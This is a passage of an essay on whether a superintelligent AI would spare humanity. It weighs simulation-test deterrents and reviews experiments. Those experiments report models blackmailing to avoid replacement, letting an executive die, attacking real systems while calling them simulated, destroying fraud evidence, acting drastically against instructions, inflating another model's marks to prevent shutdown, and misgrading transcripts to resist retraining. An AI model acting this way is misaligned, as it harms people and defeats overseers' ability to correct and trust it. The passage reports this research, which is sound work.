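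Soares also thinks some aliens might trade for humans, most likely aliens the AI would meet in space. But the AI could kill everyone and trade scans of their brains instead. Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI would have a reason to keep the original humans alive, because aliens who had picked up Earth's radio signals might recognise recreated humans as copies and trust the AI less. But aliens who want people alive might also accept a good copy, and it is hard to see why they would object to the killing but not to an AI taking over their part of the galaxy.

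### Would anyone keep the promise?

Even if people survive and are able to hand over the planets they promised, they may not want to. Matolcsi said he wanted to commit himself now, because in a million years he would be safe and might feel that ten planets was too much to give up. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written a lot about decision theory, pointed out that nothing people do today can bind their successors. He compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up.

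Matolcsi answered that the adult might well keep the promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai doubted this too. A rich person today barely notices such a sum because he has little left to buy, but future people who think every extra star could hold more happy lives might notice it very much. Soares similarly guessed that people would get more than twice as much out of one big universe as out of two small ones, and so wouldn't want to give any of theirs away.

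Nelson had tried to deal with this in 2007 by proposing what he called the Open Promise. After building a friendly superintelligence, people would ask it which promises they should have made beforehand, then keep the best one. Keeping it could use no more than 0.001 percent of their resources, and nobody would have to do anything they considered blatantly unethical.

The AI doesn't need to trust the testers very much. With the figures used earlier, it could expect to gain a hundred times what it gave up by sparing people, so it should still spare them if it thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the testers will keep their promise. One commenter suggested that an AI with no idea whether people would keep the promise might put the chance at a half. That number is fairly arbitrary, but people would have to be remarkably unreliable to bring it below 1 percent.

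Bushnaq objected that an AI that had taken over could also run simulations, and reward its younger selves in them for ignoring people. These simulations could be crude, just good enough to fool a young AI, and if AIs usually win, they will have far more resources for this than surviving humans. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would use up much more than the simulations. Humans might give up ten planets to save one because they love the people on it, but an AI that only wanted as many planets as possible would end up with fewer if it offered more than they did.

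Threats might take fewer resources than rewards, but Soares thinks a superintelligence would refuse to give in to them because doing so invites more threats. Matolcsi also opposes threats, mainly on moral grounds, and wants every AI in his simulations to end up glad that it existed. He would prefer the simulated people to be played by actors from outside the simulation, or to have no conscious experience. If neither was possible, he would give them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering.

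### Telling a test from the real world

A superintelligence might find out that it isn't in a simulation. Soares thinks the tests we could run today wouldn't fool it, because the real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation we could build. The AI could set itself a problem that is very hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring an enormous number. If it got the right answer, a great deal of computing power would have to exist somewhere.

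Far-future simulators would have many more options. Matolcsi suggests they could interfere with the AI's senses, or even with its reasoning. In the worst case, they could use a real planet where life had evolved and surround it with a shell of false stars. A young AI on such a planet would have no obvious way to tell that it wasn't on the original Earth.

The plan still requires the AI to act before it has properly investigated whether it is being tested. With the earlier figures, evidence that made a test a hundred times less likely would remove its reason to spare people, so it would want to investigate first. Under Matolcsi's rules, an AI that did so would fail. The AI would have to guess the rules, believe that someone would enforce them, and permanently limit what it could do because of simulators it had never seen. It would also have to know how to change its own goals reliably, which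 nobody can yet do for any AI.

Nelson listed several other ways the deterrent could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation. Its designers might have programmed it to assume its world is real, or it might want something that counts only outside any simulation. He admitted neither he nor his readers would accept the argument if someone tried it on them, and that nobody had changed how they lived after reading Bostrom's work on simulations. He thought people would have to be quite lucky for the deterrent to work, but that it might be worth trying with so much at stake.

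Matolcsi doesn't consider it a reliable defence either. An AI rushing to take over might kill a great many people and accept losing some of its ten planets. But he thinks the argument is strong enough that nobody should put the chance of an AI killing literally everyone above 80 percent. That seems fair if surviving civilisations are reasonably common and would give such a reward, which are the two things Soares and Dai doubt.

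### AI that thought it was in a simulation

Some recent evidence shows how AI models behave when told that their surroundings aren't real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

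The model that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Researchers later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged more readily that it might be doing harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies given the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise it as real.

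Another model checked at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped at once when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it kept going. A third model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It became much less likely to go ahead when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

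These models were trying to finish an exercise, and nothing in it suggested that anyone would reward them for mercy, so the incidents don't show how an AI would respond to Matolcsi's offer. They do show that an AI can become more reckless when it thinks it may be in a simulation, because it can tell itself that nobody will get hurt. They also cast doubt on any plan that relies on an AI to weigh the chance of a simulation fairly. Mythos 5 seems to have judged the evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task, and an AI that wanted to get rid of people could dismiss the possibility of a test in the same way.

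Anthropic then tested several models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for their real-world behaviour.

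## Experiments on what current models value when humans stand in the way

Christiano expects an AI that learns from human writing to pick up at least a slight concern for people. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers have tested it on dozens of language models, often by giving the model something to gain from a person's loss.

### Blackmail and the server room

The best-known of these experiments is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers jobs in fictional companies. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, describes a scenario in which a model reads the company's emails and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the person behind the decision is having an affair. The researchers left the model no real options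 besides accepting replacement or trying blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

In a harsher scenario, an executive is trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him. An automatic alert would bring the emergency services, but the model can cancel it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic study* describes this ability as intended for drills. Most of the models cancelled the alert and let him die. Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived" and didn't think anyone would give a current model such a role.

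The models that let the executive die had two reasons to do so. He was going to replace them, and his plans conflicted with the goal the researchers had given them. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* quotes the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which first cited the harm he intended to "critical American interests". The result therefore shows that many models would put an assigned goal above a man's life, which is closer to what Soares and Yudkowsky fear than killing to survive. It doesn't show that models will kill to survive.

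Telling the models not to jeopardise human safety made them misbehave less often, but it didn't stop them. The improvement is hard to interpret, because the instruction would influence a model that cared about people as well as one that only cared about following instructions.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It chose blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. If models misbehaved only because they thought nobody would get hurt, the rate should have been higher in the runs it called tests. But Claude itself judged which runs were real, and whatever made a run look real may also have made blackmail look attractive.

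A smaller experiment varied the framing directly. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two AI agents in a simulated world where they were running out of energy and could share it or attack each other for it. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, but in only 16.7 percent when the prompt called the situation a game. These percentages are very rough, since they would fit five attacks in six trials and one in six. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked under either prompt. Because the potential victims were other AIs, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of framing than about how models would treat people. The effect was also the opposite of the one in Anthropic's security incidents, in which models seem to have become more reckless because they thought a real setting was simulated.

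### The newer models

No Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's test, down from an earlier rate of 96 percent, according to *Teaching Claude why*, the company's 2026 account of how it changed its training. Some of the improvement may come from models recognizing the test. According to a passage from Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the model often wrote that it was probably in a test. Anthropic declined to publish full results because it didn't trust them to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

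*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage 48 times on four models and found no harmful actions. A few answers were cut off by the length limit, but the models were refusing in those too. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder scenarios that are less widely known.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, a founder is closing his startup and has paid himself $35,000 without his investors' knowledge. He asks the AI on his laptop to help with the paperwork, and eventually to remove the evidence. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 of its runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in 17 each, and GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

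These figures are not a reliable ranking of the models. The researchers developed the scenario on particular models, and they might have found a different scenario in which the models that did well here failed. Even a model that did not fail in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 16 percent.

GPT-5.5 cheated the fictional company's investors in some runs, but in another it found stronger evidence of fraud, told the company's lawyer, and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count this drastic step as a failure too, because the model should have refused to help instead of acting on its own. Still, the warning is encouraging because it suggests the model has some concern for strangers. But a small change in what the model reads can decide whether it acts on that concern.

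### Reading values from forced choices

Another approach is to ask a model many thousands of times what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models and asked which event each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first.

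They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that would explain the choices. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so each outcome gets a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², instead of a single number. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. A computer adjusts all the means and variances until they match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

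A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no sensible ranking of the three. The largest models' choices were circular in this way less than 1 percent of the time, and models' choices became more consistent as the models grew more capable.

To find an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same thing, and fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

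Here *N* might be the number of lives saved in some country, or the number of years of healthy life that a person or an AI receives. Each doubling of *N* adds the same amount of utility. Suppose *a* is 1 for both a person and an AI, while *b* is 0 for the person and 1.5 for the AI. One year for the AI is then worth e^1.5, or about 4.5, years for the person. If *a* were 0.5 for both, the exchange rate would be e³, or about 20. So a model whose utility barely rises between ten lives and a hundred can have a very large exchange rate, even if its preference between one life and another is fairly mild.

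GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but most of them strongly disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

Taken literally, curves of this shape would be good news for humanity. If a superintelligence's utilities for its own resources and for the number of people alive both followed the curve with *a* equal to 1, giving up a billionth of its resources would lower its utility by about a billionth. Letting the population fall from eight billion to one would lower it by ln(8 × 10⁹), or about 22.8. The superintelligence would therefore spare people even if it valued itself far more than any of them. Greenblatt has in mind this kind of concern for people,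 in which an AI gives up a small share of what it owns. But a curve fitted to one-letter answers is not reliable evidence of how an AI would divide up galaxies.

### How much depends on the wording

Soon after the paper appeared, one reader reran part of it and suspected that the models had misunderstood the question. They had been asked whether they would prefer people in one country or another to be saved from a terminal illness, and they may have been choosing which news they would rather hear. The reader rewrote the options to say explicitly that whoever wasn't saved would die. GPT-4o had originally valued one Japanese life as much as 6.2 American lives, and one atheist life as much as 5.9 Christian lives. With the new wording, those figures fell to 1.7 and 1.4.

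The paper's first author replied that the questions were meant to compare pieces of news, and that spelling out the deaths describes a different situation. He added that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering. That is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the numbers much less alarming, especially since a superintelligence would presumably reason before deciding what to do with humanity.

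The apparent selfishness may also have a simple explanation, which is that the model was partly answering as a person would. In the same reader's tests, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, valued years of healthy life most when they went to "you", less when the question added that "you" were an AI assistant, and least when they went to an AI assistant described in the third person.

Later studies have found the same sensitivity on a larger scale. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The broad order hardly changed, with saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above going into debt. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The rankings changed a lot within the categories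 of human life and self-preservation, which matter most here.

Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rankings the most between settings. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions tested. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. This makes it hard to say how much Claude values a human life, because its ranking apparently depends on the setting.

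Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences make sense when an outcome gets better. If a model prefers saving a forest to winning a prize, it should also prefer saving a larger forest to winning that prize. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. For each alternative, a model passed if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 58.6 percent when it reasoned first. The test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure. But a smaller version of the model did better than the full one, which is some evidence against the claim that values become more coherent as models become more capable.

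Even a coherent preference might not motivate a model to act. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) measured the preferences of seven models and could predict 94 percent of their remaining choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The sponsor would fund either something the model had ranked highly, such as saving the lives of people of a favoured nationality, or something it had ranked low.

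The offer made no detectable difference. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. The models could have done better, because their work won 76.8 percent of comparisons when they were simply urged to try hard. They did worse work for causes that most people would consider harmful, winning only 40.5 percent of comparisons against a version with no cause. The first result suggests that GPT-4o's reported preference for Japanese lives might never lead it to act. The last suggests that training can make a model reluctant to help with harm, at least when the harm is obvious.

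### Taking the side of other AIs

A superintelligence might prefer AIs to people without disliking people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues looked for an early form of this in *AI-AI Bias* (2024, later published in PNAS). They asked models to choose between two products or two scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the one the AI had described. If companies let AI choose suppliers or job applicants, people who write without AI could lose out.

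The models' preference for model-written text looks more like a shared taste than loyalty. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable sign that models favour their own writing over that of other models. A model can like a certain style of prose without siding against humanity, but people can still be harmed by a preference that isn't aimed at them. Apes lost their forests because people wanted timber, and an AI that found human work slightly worse in every comparison might gradually leave people with nothing to do.

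Other experiments have tested whether models will protect each other. All the models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes misbehaved to protect another model without being asked. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) mentions a model that inflated a weaker one's marks so that it wouldn't be shut down. The humans in these tests lost control of their software but not their lives, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model would let a person die to save another AI.

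Lynch and colleagues asked models to help with an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its inner states. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and most other models interfered in 5 to 13. Nearly all the models except Gemini told the team what they had done.

Yet Gemini showed essentially no regard for other models' welfare in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which had models run research on other models. Claude took steps to protect the models being studied 56 percent of the time, and was the only model in that setting to favour its own family. The Gemini models seemed devoted to other AIs in one study and indifferent to them in the other. The difference may come from the versions tested or the details of the scenarios, but it is a good reason not to infer much about a model's character from a single experiment.

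Concern for AIs isn't bad in itself, and a model that cares about one kind of stranger may well care about others. But a superintelligence could create as many AIs as it had room for. If it gave each of a trillion AIs the same weight as a person, people would make up less than 1 percent of those it cared about. It might still keep people alive, but it could also decide that their planet could be used to make many more AIs happy.

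### Teaching a model to care

Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came mostly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Later training, which was mostly on ordinary chat, did not remove it. This complicates the hope that human writing will make AI kind, because people have written a great deal about kindness but also about blackmail and about machines that kill to stay switched on.

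Training a model on similar scenes in which an AI behaves well lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When Anthropic rewrote the AI's answers so that it also considered its values and explained its choice, the rate fell to 3 percent.

Anthropic also taught a model to resist blackmailing people using examples in which the AI faced no temptation. In these, a person with an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. This training produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about the character it wants Claude to have, along with stories about AIs behaving admirably, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

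This is probably the best evidence that engineers can give a model something like the care Hinton hopes for. The training looked nothing like the test, so the model can't have memorised the right response to an affair and a shutdown notice. It must have learned something more general, perhaps to care about people, or perhaps how an AI that cares about people would behave.

Training a model on the test scenes themselves can easily make it look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone after training on artificial temptations, but in less familiar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

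Newer models have generally improved on broader tests as well. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less inclined than Sonnet 4.6 to do risky things on its own initiative, and that the company's more capable recent models were better aligned still. So greater ability doesn't have to come with worse behaviour, at least at today's levels. But that September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing security exercises in which earlier models had broken into real systems.

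Some models now act to preserve what they have learned. Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade transcripts in which Claude refused to help with mass surveillance, or with experiments meant to distress AIs. The correct grade was that Claude had not followed its instructions. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 85.6 percent of the time when told that the correct one would be used to train such refusals away, but only 16.7 percent of the time when told that it would strengthen them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely gave the wrong grade in either case, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to approve of.

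Many people would sympathise with a grader who didn't want to help build a more obedient surveillance tool. But the same behaviour would make a mistaken value just as hard to remove, which was the problem with Hinton's AI mother.

### From a model to a superintelligence

The server-room test requires a much greater sacrifice than a superintelligence would have to make. The model can save the executive only by accepting its replacement and giving up its goal. Christiano's argument is about an AI that could save everyone by giving up perhaps a billionth of its resources. A model that wouldn't save the executive might easily make that much smaller sacrifice. A more informative experiment would vary the sacrifice to find how small it must be before nearly every model saves the executive.

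A superintelligence would also have options that today's models lack. A model that refuses to blackmail an engineer gives up very little, because it probably couldn't have done much with the extra time. No current model has really faced the chance to take over the world, and researchers can't convincingly offer that chance to a system clever enough to see that the scenario is fake. The models in Lynch and colleagues' main examples didn't mention being in a test, but the researchers say this is far from enough to rule out that the models knew.

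Current experiments can't show whether a model refuses to harm people because it cares about them or because it has learned to act out a character who does. The difference may hardly matter for a chatbot that always stays in character, but it would matter a great deal if a superintelligence eventually faced a situation its learned character didn't cover. Anthropic says its methods aren't yet good enough to rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

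A superintelligence will also have gone through far more training than any model so far, much of it probably aimed at solving hard problems. Anthropic tested whether its improvements to models' behaviour survive further training by rewarding several versions of a small model for good answers over many rounds. The versions that started out better behaved were still ahead at the end. But the test used only training meant to make models less harmful, which is the kind least likely to make their behaviour worse. Months of rewards for finishing a task by whatever means worked would be a much harder test of whether concern for people lasts.
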